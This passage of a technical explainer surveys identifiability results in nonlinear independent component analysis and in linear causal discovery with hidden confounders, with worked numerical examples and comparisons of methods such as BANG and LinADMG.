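Time-contrastive learning uses artificial classes, but the algebra is the same for real ones. A standard classifier computes features h(x) and gives class y a probability proportional to exp(w_yᵀh(x)), where w_y is a vector of weights for that class. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two such networks that assign the same probabilities to every input. Comparing each class with a reference class gives

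(w_y − w₀)ᵀh(x) = (w′_y − w′₀)ᵀh′(x).

With M features, M of these equations determine h′(x) as an invertible linear function of h(x) if the M difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks. This requires at least M + 1 classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, which is enough for a network with 768 features but not for one with 2,048. In the larger network, at least 1,049 directions of the feature space have no effect on the predictions, so training on the labels does not determine them.

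The theorem also covers language models, whose classes are the possible next tokens. In 2020, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the models' last-layer features were closer to being linear functions of one another than their features from three earlier layers, as one would expect from the theorem. But the theorem assumes nothing about how the data arise, so it relates two networks only to each other, and both could miss the true latent variables in the same way.

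Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, add a model of the data in order to connect the features to the true latent variables:

- The latent variables z form a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions.
- Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its points have density proportional to exp(κ v_cᵀz). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a round Gaussian cloud confined to the sphere, and a larger κ makes the cloud tighter.
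- The centres are numerous and spread out.
- An injective function turns z into the observation x, so different latent points never produce the same x.

They prove that if a continuous network minimises the cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers) over this distribution, its features are a linear function of z. For equally common classes, we can see this from the log-odds between class c and a reference class. These equal κ(v_c − v₀)ᵀz, which is linear in z, and in the trained network they are also linear in the features.

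As with Gaussian sources whose means change, this leaves a linear mixture of the latent variables. The spread of the centres also matters. If they all lay on the equator of a three-dimensional sphere, the log-odds would not depend on the height of z, and the classifier would not need to represent it.

In simulations by Reizinger and colleagues (2024), a linear function of the features explained 99.8 per cent of the variance of the latent variables with 5 dimensions and 100 classes. This fell to 82.1 per cent with 20 dimensions, and to 65.5 per cent with 5 dimensions but much tighter classes (κ = 50 instead of 10). Replacing the assumed distribution with a Gaussian hardly changed the result, but a Laplace distribution reduced the figure to 85.4 per cent.

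They also examined networks trained on ImageNet. Linear classifiers could use the networks' features to predict most of the properties that human annotators had marked in the pictures. Some of these properties, such as brightness, were also predictable from the raw pixels, and Reizinger and colleagues accept that the marked properties are probably not the true latent variables. The results modestly support the theorem, but its data model is hard to believe for photographs. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) call spherical latent spaces with such simple clusters "neither principled nor realistic". They also note that it is unclear whether larger datasets help because of their size or because they tend to be more diverse.

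### When the label changes the wrong things

The nonlinear method, like the linear one, fails when the sources' variances rise and fall in proportion. If two Gaussian voices have equal variances in every segment, the columns of L are identical, and the differences in log-density determine only s₁² + s₂². The voices' joint distribution is then round in every segment, so the rotation by circles produces false sources that fit every segment, however many there are. This problem is detectable from the data, because two recordings should yield two linearly independent differences and here they yield only one.

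The choice of label can also make the sources dependent. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner give the example u = x₁ = s₁ + s₂. Given u, s₁ equals u − s₂, so the sources are dependent. If a label computed from the recordings could work, that would contradict the impossibility result, because anyone can compute such a label.

A hidden common cause can likewise make the sources dependent within each environment. If this dependence is the same in every environment, we can replace the sum of the bᵢ(sᵢ) in step 1 with any joint function b(s), and it still cancels in step 2. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe an extension of nonlinear ICA based on this cancellation, called independently modulated component analysis. However, linear ICA can no longer remove the remaining linear mixture, because it requires independent sources.

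A label that changes the mixing is more treacherous. Let two speakers with Gaussian voices of constant variance 1 each have a microphone, and let each microphone also pick up a fraction r of the other voice:

x₁ = s₁ + r s₂

x₂ = r s₁ + s₂

As the speakers move closer together, r rises from 0 to ¼ and then to ½. The voices themselves never change. Now consider the sum and the difference of the recordings, each divided by √2:

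| r | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¼ | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| ½ | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated Gaussians in all three segments, and therefore independent. Their variances change in different proportions, so L has full rank. A model with a fixed mixing function and these two variables as sources fits the data exactly and meets every condition of the theorem, but each of its sources is an equal blend of the two voices. More data of this kind would not reveal the mistake, so the analyst has to know that the microphones and speakers stayed where they were.

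Hyvärinen and Morioka met a similar problem in 2016, when they applied time-contrastive learning to magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine people. A single classifier trained on segments from all sessions mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions. They therefore gave each session its own last layer, so the network only had to distinguish segments within a session. The sessions still shared the layers that compute the features, so the method still assumed one mixing function for all nine people.

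## Proofs for nonlinear mixtures that restrict the mixing function

Many datasets have no useful labels. Another group of theorems needs only one unlabelled dataset but allows fewer mixing functions. The restriction must allow the mixing function f and exclude the rival f∘a⁻¹ for every map a that blends the sources without changing their distribution, such as the Gaussian rotation.

If no permitted function gives independent outputs, the data refute a restriction of this kind. Finding a permitted function that does give them cannot confirm the restriction, because f and f∘a⁻¹ fit the recordings equally well, so researchers have to justify it from what they know about how the recordings arose.

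### Maps that preserve angles

The restrictions mostly concern the Jacobian of f, whose i-th column lists how much each recording changes when source i changes slightly. In linear ICA, whitening makes the mixing matrix orthogonal. Requiring the Jacobian to be orthogonal at every point would extend this property to nonlinear mixtures, but no nonlinear function meets that requirement when there are as many recordings as sources. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, point out that a function with such a Jacobian must have the form f(s) = Rs + b, where R is a constant orthogonal matrix, so it can only rotate or reflect the sources and shift them.

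A conformal map may also stretch space by a factor that varies from point to point, as long as it stretches equally in all directions. It therefore preserves angles, as Mercator's map of the world does while enlarging Greenland. For two sources there are many such maps. If s₁ and s₂ are positive, one example is

x₁ = s₁² − s₂²

x₂ = 2s₁s₂

whose columns (2s₁, 2s₂) and (−2s₂, 2s₁) are perpendicular and equally long. In three or more dimensions, by a theorem of Liouville from 1850, only shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings and inversions (which send a point at distance r from some centre to distance 1/r) remain, along with their combinations. In three dimensions, ten numbers describe any of them.

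Buchholz and colleagues prove that, for three or more sources, conformal mixtures determine the sources up to order, sign, shift and one common scale. At most one source may be Gaussian, and each needs a reasonably smooth density on some interval. They also prove a version for two sources with bounded ranges, a case in which Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result left a rotation undetermined.

Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, object that such a small class of mixing functions is too restrictive for most real processes. The objection is weaker when recordings outnumber sources, because the extra dimensions allow more mixing functions. For example, a sheet of paper can only slide and turn within a plane, but in three dimensions we can also roll it up without changing any angle on it. The theorem of Buchholz and colleagues covers this case too.

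Looser restrictions can fail completely to identify the sources, as Buchholz and colleagues show for functions that preserve volume. For every volume-preserving mixture, there are others that produce the same recordings from sources with the same distribution. They compare these functions to the motion of an incompressible fluid, which we can stir in endless ways.

### Independent mechanism analysis

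Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian to be orthogonal but lets their lengths differ. This allows many more functions than the conformal ones. For example, it allows the change from polar to Cartesian coordinates, x₁ = r cos θ and x₂ = r sin θ, where the sources are the distance r and the angle θ. The Jacobian's columns, (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ), are orthogonal and have lengths 1 and r.

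Gresele and colleagues take the idea from the principle of independent causal mechanisms in causality research, which holds that a causal process consists of modules that do not inform or influence one another. In the crowded room, each speaker's column depends on where that speaker stands, and speakers do not normally choose their positions based on how the other speakers' voices reach the microphones. Independently chosen directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many recordings. The cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 0.64 in absolute value with two recordings, but 0.008 with 10,000. This motivation is therefore much stronger for images than for two microphones.

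An older version of the principle requires only that the mixing function be unrelated to the distribution of the sources. Gresele and colleagues show that this does not help, because the condition holds automatically for uniform sources, and the Darmois construction always produces uniform sources.

They measure the departure from orthogonality with a contrast:

c(f, s) = Σ log‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log|det J(s)|

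The sum is the log-volume of a rectangular box whose sides are as long as the columns, and the second term is the log-volume of the slanted box that the columns span. The volumes are equal only if the columns are perpendicular. For two columns that meet at an angle φ, the contrast is −log sin φ, which is 0 at 90°, 0.14 at 60° and 0.69 at 30°. Distorting each source separately only rescales the columns, so the contrast doesn't change.

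The contrast excludes the Darmois construction whenever any two recordings are dependent. In a Darmois solution, the first recording depends only on the first output, the second on the first two, and so on. The last output affects only the last recording, so the other columns of the Jacobian can be perpendicular to the last column only if their last entries are zero. Repeating the argument for the earlier columns makes every off-diagonal entry zero. Each recording would then depend on a single output, so the recordings would be independent. Gresele and colleagues also exclude the Gaussian rotation if the true mixture is conformal and the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian source with others.

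Excluding two families of false solutions does not exclude all of them. Lin's counting argument is encouraging, because requiring the Jacobian's columns to be orthogonal supplies one equation for every pair of columns, exactly as many as a nonlinear mixture lacks. But supplying the right number of equations does not prove that the sources are identifiable. For two sources, requiring the mixing function to preserve area also supplies the one missing equation, yet the sources remain unidentifiable.

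Buchholz and colleagues found a family of counterexamples. One is a cloud of stars that looks the same in every direction. Each star's position can be described by its distance, latitude and longitude around any chosen axis. For every choice of axis, the three coordinates are independent and the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian are orthogonal. However, latitude around one axis depends on both latitude and longitude around another, so the positions of the stars do not determine a single set of sources.

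They regard such data as exceptional, like Gaussian sources in linear ICA, and conjecture that typical IMA mixtures are identifiable. They prove a weaker result, that the recordings determine f everywhere if we know f at the start, it then changes smoothly while its columns stay orthogonal, and we always know it near the edges of the sources' ranges. If the columns did not have to stay orthogonal, a rotation by circles could grow in the interior without changing the data.

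*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that orthogonal columns and independence identify the sources unless several are Gaussian. The star coordinates are a counterexample to this general claim, since none of them has to be Gaussian. A valid theorem must exclude them another way, perhaps by requiring f to stay invertible at the edges of the ranges, where longitudes 0° and 360° meet. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) and Forré both treat full identifiability under IMA as unproved.

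If the real mixture violates IMA, false sources can have a lower contrast than the true ones. In the exponential example, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, the true columns meet at 45° and have a contrast of 0.35. The false sources, which are the total and the second source's share of it, have an average contrast of 0.13. Whitening would make the columns orthogonal in this linear example, but generally not in a nonlinear one. Orthogonality also depends on the units of the recordings, so turning up one microphone usually destroys it. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) describes a likely violation in a cinema, where engineers position each loudspeaker with the others in mind.

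Gresele and colleagues use the causal principle to justify assuming orthogonality, which could otherwise seem merely convenient. Buchholz and colleagues add that training variational autoencoders tends to produce orthogonal columns and often yields meaningful coordinates. This is evidence about the algorithms more than about the world, and they accept that IMA still needs confirmation on real data.

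### Structural sparsity

Structural sparsity restricts which sources affect which recordings, but not the form of the effect. Zheng and colleagues require that for every source there is a set of recordings that all pick it up and have no other source in common. The following pattern qualifies, although no recording picks up one source alone:

| Recording | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | yes | yes | no |
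| x₂ | no | yes | yes |
| x₃ | yes | no | yes |

Only s₁ affects both x₁ and x₃, only s₂ affects both x₁ and x₂, and only s₃ affects both x₂ and x₃. If s₂ also affected x₃, it would affect every observed variable that s₁ affects, and the condition would fail for s₁.

Among all the models that fit the data, the analyst chooses one with the fewest "yes" entries. The proof that this recovers the sources goes roughly as follows:

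1. Number the recovered sources so that each true source depends on the recovered source with the same number. This is always possible because the map between them is invertible.
2. Unless influences cancel, a recording that picks up s₁ then depends on the first recovered source, and likewise for the others. The recovered pattern therefore contains the true one. Since it has no more entries, the two are identical.
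3. Suppose that s₁ also depends on the second recovered source. Again barring cancellation, every recording that picks up s₁ depends on that source too, so by step 2 it also picks up s₂.
4. This contradicts structural sparsity, so each true source depends on only one recovered source.

For three recordings, a Darmois solution has 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 non-zero entries, as many as the table, so a preference for sparse models cannot exclude it. Its outputs are independent blends of the sources. Zheng and colleagues present the assumption about cancellation as a technical condition that almost always holds with enough data, but in this example it is the only assumption that excludes the Darmois solution.

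Zheng and Zhang extended the theorem in 2023 to mixtures with more recordings than sources, and noted that the sparsity condition is then much easier to satisfy. If the recordings are millions of pixels, for example, each source needs only one or two suitable pixels. Extra recordings can also give false solutions more non-zero entries than the true one, which is how sparsity can separate even Gaussian sources in a linear mixture. Suppose microphones 1 and 2 pick up only one Gaussian hum, microphones 4 and 5 only another, and microphone 3 both. The mixing matrix has six non-zero entries. If we rotate the hums so that each new source contains both, both new columns are non-zero at microphones 1, 2, 4 and 5, and at most one of them can be zero at microphone 3, so the rotated matrix has at least nine non-zero entries.

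This does not contradict the earlier result about Gaussian sources. Both matrices still fit the recordings equally well, and only the assumption that the real one is sparse decides between them. Nor does it always decide. Consider the Gaussian mixture

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂

x₂ = 2s₂ + s₃

x₃ = 2s₃ + s₁

which has the pattern in the table. Swapping the coefficients 2 and 1 in every line leaves all the variances at 5 and all the covariances at 2, and both versions are equally sparse. Zheng and colleagues' theorem for Gaussian mixtures with extra recordings excludes this case by limiting how much the columns overlap.

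Sparsity fails if many microphones stand close together among a group of animals, because each one picks up nearly every animal. It can also fail when the mechanism is simple, as in another example from Zheng and colleagues, where countless rays of sunlight all affect the angle of every shadow in much the same way. They defend the assumption by pointing to sparse interactions in gene regulation and other living systems, and to the small number of laws in physics, but call it "not an irrefutable principle". In 2022 they tested the assumption on drawings of triangles, where the recovered coordinates visibly corresponded to rotation, width, height and grey level.

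If only some sources meet the sparsity or independence conditions, Zheng and Zhang can still recover those sources, but they need labelled environments. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such assumptions usually can't be verified, and study what can be recovered when they fail. They prove that a preference for sparsity still separates the latent variables that two groups of recordings share from those that affect only one group, even if the latent variables are dependent. In the table, comparing x₁ with x₂ separates s₂ from s₁ and s₃.

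### Piecewise-affine functions and Gaussian mixtures

Assumptions about the source distributions can help once f is restricted to a smaller class. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) combines analytic mixing functions, which equal a power series near every point, with sources whose distributions are similar to the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in its density. The Gaussian rotation uses each source's distribution function, which is not analytic at the peak, so the alternative mixing function it produces generally isn't analytic either.

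*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that f is piecewise affine and that the latent variables follow a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made up of several Gaussian clusters. A piecewise-affine function divides the latent space into regions and applies one matrix and one shift in each. Neural networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, input), are functions of this kind. The analyst does not need to know how many clusters there are or which one produced a given observation, and the latent variables may be dependent.

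Suppose every observation in some small patch comes from exactly one latent point, and a single affine piece of f produces the whole patch. The density on the patch is then that of a Gaussian mixture after an affine map. Such densities are analytic, so their values on the patch determine them everywhere, including at clusters far outside it. One patch therefore determines the whole latent distribution up to an affine map. If f is also continuous and never sends two latent points to the same observation, the data determine f up to the same affine map.

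Kivva and colleagues reduce this ambiguity to order, scale and shift by also assuming that the latent variables are independent within each cluster, and that for at least one pair of clusters, the variance of each latent variable changes by a different factor from one cluster to the other. The clusters then serve the same purpose as environments with changing variances, but they don't need to be labeled.

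The patch is necessary. If f(z) = |z|, a cluster centred at −1 produces the same observations as one of the same width centred at 1. Three equal clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 therefore produce the same observations as equal clusters centred at −2, 1 and 3. No affine map turns one set into the other, because the gaps between the centres are 1 and 4 in the first set and 3 and 2 in the second.

Kivva and colleagues can answer the objection that their assumptions are merely convenient by pointing out that practitioners already use ReLU networks and Gaussian mixtures, and that together these can approximate any distribution. But they acknowledge that this describes the estimators, and that real mechanisms may not be piecewise affine. This flexibility also makes the model hard to refute with finite data. With enough affine pieces, we can approximate both a smooth mixture f and its rival f∘a⁻¹,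 which gives two permitted models with almost identical data but very different latent variables. By the theorem, we could tell them apart if we knew the exact data distribution, but we might not be able to with a sample of realistic size.

In 2026 Wu removed the requirements that f be continuous and invertible. Take the function

x = −z if z < 0

x = z + 1 if z ≥ 0

which jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. An observation of 3 could come from z = −3 or from z = 2. Observations between 0 and 1 come only from the first piece, while both pieces contribute above 1. As x passes 1, the formula for the density gains exactly one new term, which is the latent mixture shifted by 1. Comparing the formulas on the two sides therefore reveals the latent distribution up to an affine map. For |z|, both pieces start at x = 0, so we cannot separate their contributions. Wu's theorem needs only a boundary at which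 one piece starts or stops alone, even if every observation has several possible latent values.

It also requires that no two combinations of a piece and a cluster produce the same Gaussian among the observations, in both the true and the fitted model. Further conditions then give further levels of recovery, each of which includes the conditions above it:

| What the data determine | Added condition | In the example |
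|---|---|---|
| The latent distribution, up to an affine map | Some piece starts or stops alone | The clusters, up to shift and scale |
| The mixing function, up to the same map | Every piece does so somewhere, and no affine map except the identity preserves the mixture | Both pieces and the jump |
| The probabilities of the latent values behind each observation | None | For x = 3, the chances of z = −3 and z = 2 |
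| The latent value behind each observation | f is invertible | Not possible |

Two equal clusters centred at −1 and 1 would fail at the second level, because a reflection leaves the pair unchanged. None of the levels requires the latent variables to be independent. If the variables are independent within each cluster and their variances meet a further condition, the affine map can only reorder, scale and shift them.

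Wu defends these conditions by arguing that they exclude only coincidences. If the clusters and pieces are drawn at random, the conditions hold with probability 1, although for continuous functions this is partly a conjecture. The argument assumes that the true mechanism is piecewise affine with Gaussian clusters. An analyst can check the conditions on a fitted model, but Wu notes that if the true mechanism doesn't meet them, no training objective can fix that.

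Distinguishing mixing functions also takes many more samples when a model nearly violates the conditions. In a one-dimensional example, Wu calculates that the number of samples a test needs to tell the true function from a rival rises from 29 to 29,211 as the mixture approaches a symmetric one. Wu also proves that models that produce similar data must have similar mixing functions and latent distributions, but only within fixed limits on their complexity and on how close they come to violating the conditions. The theorems require as many observed variables as latent ones, so they do not yet cover images, which have far more pixels than latent variables.

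## Proofs that recover causal effects despite hidden common causes

In the medicine example, assuming linear equations and non-Gaussian noise left two possible effects of the dose on recovery, 0.5 and −0.5. To choose between them, we need another assumption, which could be about the causal graph, the type of noise or how the data change between environments.

### Mixed graphs

A mixed graph shows the influence of hidden variables without including them as nodes. A directed edge X → Y means that one observed variable has a direct effect on another. A bidirected edge X ↔ Y means that some hidden variable influences both, along paths that pass through no other observed variable. The medicine example has the edges dose → recovery and dose ↔ recovery. Statisticians call a pair with both kinds of edge a bow.

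Leaving out a bidirected edge between two variables means assuming that their noise terms are independent, and this assumption makes it possible to find the causal effects.

In 2023 Wang and Drton proved that the data determine both the graph and all the causal effects if the noise is non-Gaussian and the graph has no cycles or bows. Their algorithm, BANG, tests residuals for independence. Schkoda, Robeva and Drton (2024), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding*, point out that BANG allows hidden causes to act nonlinearly, unlike the other methods they review.

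Ruling out bows excludes the common case in which a treatment directly affects an outcome and a hidden cause affects both. The theorem still covers a medicine that works only by lowering blood pressure, even if unmeasured severity affects both dose and recovery. The edges are then dose → blood pressure → recovery and dose ↔ recovery, so no pair of variables has both a directed and a bidirected edge.

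### Known graphs with arbitrary confounding

Some graphs with bows also determine the effects. *Parameter Identification in Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models under General Confounding* (Tramontano, Drton and Etesami, 2024) assumes a known mixed graph and linear effects among the observed variables. Noise terms joined by a bidirected edge may depend on each other in any way.

This freedom makes the original medicine example harder. If the true effect is β and an analyst proposes β′ instead, the noise of recovery gains the term (β − β′) × dose. This changes how the noise depends on the dose, but the model allows any dependence, so every value of β′ fits, whereas only two values fit under linear confounding. Tramontano and colleagues prove that whenever the effects in a graph are not unique in their model, infinitely many sets of effects fit.

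Their opening example is an instrumental variable, based on a 1999 study by Evans and Ringel. Let X₁ be the tax on cigarettes, X₂ a pregnant woman's smoking and X₃ the baby's birth weight:

X₁ = ε₁

X₂ = λ₁₂X₁ + ε₂

X₃ = λ₂₃X₂ + ε₃

Smoking and birth weight form a bow, because poverty, for instance, may affect both. The tax shares no hidden cause with either and affects birth weight only through smoking. The effect of smoking is therefore

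λ₂₃ = Cov(X₁, X₃) / Cov(X₁, X₂).

If a higher tax goes with two fewer cigarettes a day and 30 more grams of birth weight, dividing 30 by two shows that each daily cigarette reduces birth weight by 15 grams. This formula fails if the tax does not affect smoking, because the denominator is then zero. For this reason, Tramontano and colleagues study generic identifiability, which allows identification to fail at such exceptional values.

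Covariances are enough for the tax example, but not for the following graph. The dose of a medicine affects recovery both directly and through blood pressure. Two common causes are hidden: age affects dose and blood pressure, and wealth affects dose and recovery. The graph has eight unknowns (three effects, three noise variances and two noise covariances), but three variables have only six variances and covariances.

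Non-Gaussianity supplies the missing information. A rival set of effects replaces the true noise terms with blends of them, and these blends must still be independent wherever the graph has no bidirected edge. Tramontano and colleagues assume that two blends can be independent only if two conditions hold:

- No noise term appears in both.
- No term in one shares a bidirected edge with a term in the other.

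Without bidirected edges, this is the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. In our graph, the noise terms of blood pressure and recovery must be independent. If a rival model adds some of the dose's noise to blood pressure's, that term becomes dependent on recovery's noise, because wealth links the dose's noise to recovery's. Adding the dose's noise to recovery's also makes the two terms dependent, because age links the dose's noise to blood pressure's. Adding blood pressure's noise to recovery's would make the two terms share a component. No rival model remains, even though the dose's effects on blood pressure and recovery are both part of bows.

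The general criterion depends on which ancestors of a variable v (its direct and indirect causes) can be ruled out of v's noise in this way. An ancestor qualifies if it has no bidirected edge to v, or if it has a bidirected edge to a third variable that has none to v. All direct effects on v are generically identifiable exactly when each of v's direct causes can be reached by its own directed path from a qualifying ancestor, with no variable shared between paths. A direct cause that itself qualifies counts as a path of length zero. In a graph without bows, every direct cause qualifies, so the criterion is always met. In the birth weight example, the tax qualifies and has a directed path to smoking.

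The blood test that singled out the correct effect under linear confounding does not help here. Severity creates bidirected edges between every pair of dose, recovery and test result. The dose does not qualify because it has no edge to a variable that recovery is not also connected to.

A computer can check the criterion quickly. Tramontano and colleagues drew 5,000 random graphs per setting, with 25 or 50 variables, and most of those with an edge density below 0.4 met it. To estimate the effects, they look for values that make the noise terms as independent as the graph requires. In their simulations, a method based on covariances was more accurate than theirs on the instrumental variable graph. On a three-variable graph whose effects cannot be identified from covariances, only their method improved with more data.

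The assumption about blends can fail even when no variable is Gaussian. If two noise terms are both mixtures of the same two independent variables, with no noise of their own, a linear transformation can recover those variables. Tramontano and colleagues show that such cases are exceptional in two broad classes of models. The analyst still has to assume that the graph is correct, especially where it omits edges.

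### Gaussian noise with non-Gaussian hidden causes

The medicine example has two solutions because the dose's own noise and the severity can exchange roles. They can't do so if one is Gaussian and the other is not. Sanjaroon and Ramazi (2025) use this difference in *Linear SCM Identification in the Presence of Confounders and Gaussian Noise*. They assume that all the noise terms are Gaussian and that the hidden causes contain no Gaussian part, number no more than the observed variables, and have linearly independent effects.

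The data then determine the total effect of each hidden cause on each observed variable. In the medicine example, we can subtract the contribution of severity from the covariance matrix. This leaves the covariance matrix of Nᵢ and 0.5Nᵢ + Nⱼ, and regressing the second on the first gives the correct effect, 0.5.

The regression assumes that the dose comes before recovery. If the noise is Gaussian, the direction can't be determined from the data, so a model in which recovery affects the dose fits equally well. With n observed variables there are at most n! models, one for each causal order, so knowing the order leaves only one. If the noise is non-Gaussian, the order can be determined from the data, but several effects may be possible for the same order.

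### Finding the effects one variable at a time

If all the noise is non-Gaussian but the graph is unknown, the analyst can still try to list every set of causal effects that fits the data. Schkoda and colleagues do this by solving equations in the cumulants of the data, without using overcomplete ICA.

The third-order cumulant c₁₁₂ uses X₁ twice and X₂ once. If X₁ affects X₂ with strength b and they have no hidden common cause, then c₁₁₂ = b c₁₁₁ and c₁₂₂ = b c₁₁₂. The noise of X₂ does not appear because it is independent of X₁. Each hidden common cause adds a term to these cumulants with its own multiplier in place of b, and the rank of a matrix of cumulants gives the number of multipliers. If the matrix is built for the wrong causal direction, its rank is generally higher by one.

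The method proceeds as follows:

1. For every pair of variables and both directions, test for no hidden common cause, then one, then two, until the matrix has the required low rank. Choose a variable that no other observed variable influences. In every pair, it needs no more hidden causes as the cause than as the effect.
2. For this variable and each of the others, solve a polynomial equation for the possible effects.
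3. Estimate the cumulants of the hidden causes in each pair. If the same values turn up in two pairs, treat them as one hidden cause that influences both.
4. Remove the chosen variable and its hidden causes. Their individual values are unknown, so subtract their contributions from the cumulants instead of from the data.
5. Repeat with the remaining variables, then exchange the roles of sources where possible to list the other solutions.

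The medicine example illustrates the second step. Suppose that the dose's noise is exponential with variance 1, that severity follows the mirror image of the same distribution, and that both have mean 0. Their third cumulants are 2 and −2, and their fourth cumulants are both 6. For dose and recovery this gives c₁₁₁ = 0, c₁₁₂ = 2 and c₁₂₂ = 0, and at fourth order c₁₁₁₁ = 12, c₁₁₁₂ = 0 and c₁₁₂₂ = 3. The effect b must make the determinant of these three rows zero:

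(1, b, b²)

(0, 2, 0)

(12, 0, 3)

The determinant is 6 − 24b², which is zero when b is 0.5 or −0.5. These are the two effects found earlier, and the calculation needed only cumulants of the recorded data.

Schkoda and colleagues prove that, given exact cumulants, the method returns every mixing matrix compatible with the data, provided that at each stage every hidden cause of the chosen variable can be paired with a different observed variable that it also affects directly. This condition fails if two hidden causes affect only the chosen variable and the same second one. The equations for their cumulants then have too few constraints, which the algorithm can detect.

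They also count how many solutions keep the graph as sparse as possible. In the example with age and wealth, three sets of effects fit the data, but two of them require a hidden common cause of blood pressure and recovery that the true graph lacks. Choosing the sparsest graph therefore leaves only the true effects.

In 2024 Schkoda and colleagues compared the recursive method with reconstruction ICA on six small graphs, with 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. Reconstruction ICA, which was given the true number of hidden variables, usually estimated the mixing matrix more accurately, especially from small samples, but barely improved with more data. The recursive method had higher precision and lower recall, which they attribute to its requirement that the graph be acyclic. It needs only an upper limit on the number of hidden common causes per pair, and setting this limit one too high did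 little harm. However, it became less accurate on graphs with more variables because errors accumulate from one stage to the next. It also relies on high-order cumulants, which are hard to estimate, and each additional hidden cause requires higher orders.

### Several environments

Changing environments can make the effects identifiable even if all the noise is Gaussian. In the severity model, if Nₖ, Nᵢ and Nⱼ each have variance 1, a regression of recovery on dose has slope β + g, where β = 0.5 is the true effect and g = −0.5 is the bias from severity, so the slope is 0. In a second hospital, every influence on dose, including severity, has twice the effect on it, so the bias halves and the slope becomes 0.25.

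The analyst can see that the dose's noise doubled and that the spread of recovery around the regression line did not change. If the analyst also knows that the dose comes first, the two equations β + g = 0 and β + g/2 = 0.25 give β = 0.5.

*Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* turns this idea into a general method that does not need the causal order. Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane released it in October 2026 under the name LinADMG. In environment τ, their model is

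X^τ = BX^τ + Z^τ, and therefore X^τ = (I − B)⁻¹Z^τ.

The effects in B are the same everywhere. The noise terms in Z^τ may be dependent, and their distribution changes between environments. LinADMG has three steps:

1. Recover the mixing matrix (I − B)⁻¹ up to the order and scale of its columns, with any method that can identify dependent latent variables.
2. Invert the matrix, then match its rows to the observed variables and rescale them as LiNGAM does. This gives I − B.
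3. Compute the noise terms, Z^τ = (I − B)X^τ, and test every pair for dependence. Draw a bidirected edge between two variables if their noise terms are dependent.

For the first step, Xu and colleagues use four alternatives to ICA, each with its own assumption about how the environments differ:

- **Scaling:** each environment multiplies every noise term by its own factor, as in the second hospital.
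- **Gaussian clusters:** the noise terms are independent Gaussians within each environment, and their variances change by different factors. The analyst pools the data without labels, so the environment itself acts as the hidden common cause.
- **Masking:** some noise terms are switched off in each environment. For any given term, the environments without it must together contain all the others.
- **Hard interventions:** the noise terms cause one another, and each environment cuts some of them off from their causes. The targets may be unknown but must vary enough.

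If the first step succeeds, the second recovers every direct effect, with or without bows, and the third draws no false bidirected edge. The third step can miss a true bidirected edge if the contributions of Gaussian hidden causes cancel, as in the earlier example with Z₁ = U₁ + U₂ and Z₂ = U₁ − U₂, but this does not affect the estimated effects. To recover the whole mixed graph, Xu and colleagues rule out such cancellation by assuming that any two variables with a hidden common cause have dependent noise terms in every environment. A graph without bows can violate this condition, as in the example with Z₁ and Z₂, and a graph with a bow can satisfy it, as in the medicine example.

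The assumptions of the first step matter more. Suppose that in the second hospital only the dose's own noise Nᵢ doubles, while doctors respond to severity as before. The slope is then 0.3, and an analyst who assumes that the whole noise term was rescaled obtains an effect of about 0.98 instead of 0.5. The wrong model reproduces the covariances of both hospitals exactly, though data from a third hospital might reveal the error.

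The scaling theorem also requires the environments to vary a great deal. Its condition involves all products of four scale factors, and ten noise terms give 715 such products. If the matrix of these products must have full column rank, as the uniqueness argument seems to require, the theorem needs at least 715 environments. The simulations often worked with far fewer, so the condition is probably stronger than necessary.

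### How well LinADMG works

Xu and colleagues tested each version on simulated data that matched its assumptions. The main setting had ten observed variables, 20 direct effects and Gaussian noise, with 5,000 samples per environment (50,000 for hard interventions). The table gives the F1 score averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means that a method found all the edges and added no false ones. The comparison methods include a regression-based version of LiNGAM, BANG, and RCD, a 2020 method that uses independence tests to look for hidden causes.

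| Change between environments | Direct effects: LinADMG | Direct effects: LiNGAM | Hidden causes: LinADMG | Hidden causes: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.31 (RCD) |
| Gaussian clusters | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.95 (BANG) |
| Masking | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.26 (RCD) |
| Hard interventions | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.31 (RCD) |

LiNGAM was better than LinADMG at finding direct effects in two of the four settings, although it assumes that no hidden common causes exist. It was also better under scaling when there were no hidden common causes, scoring 1.00 against 0.91. Tripling the number of environments raised LinADMG's scores under scaling to 0.98 for direct effects and 0.93 for hidden causes. With hard interventions, LinADMG scored 0.99 and 0.97 for five variables, but doubling the number of environments for ten variables reduced its score for direct effects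 to 0.38.

The guarantee against false bidirected edges also requires exact noise terms. In the masking simulations with no hidden common causes, LinADMG returned an average of 24 bidirected edges among the 45 pairs of variables.

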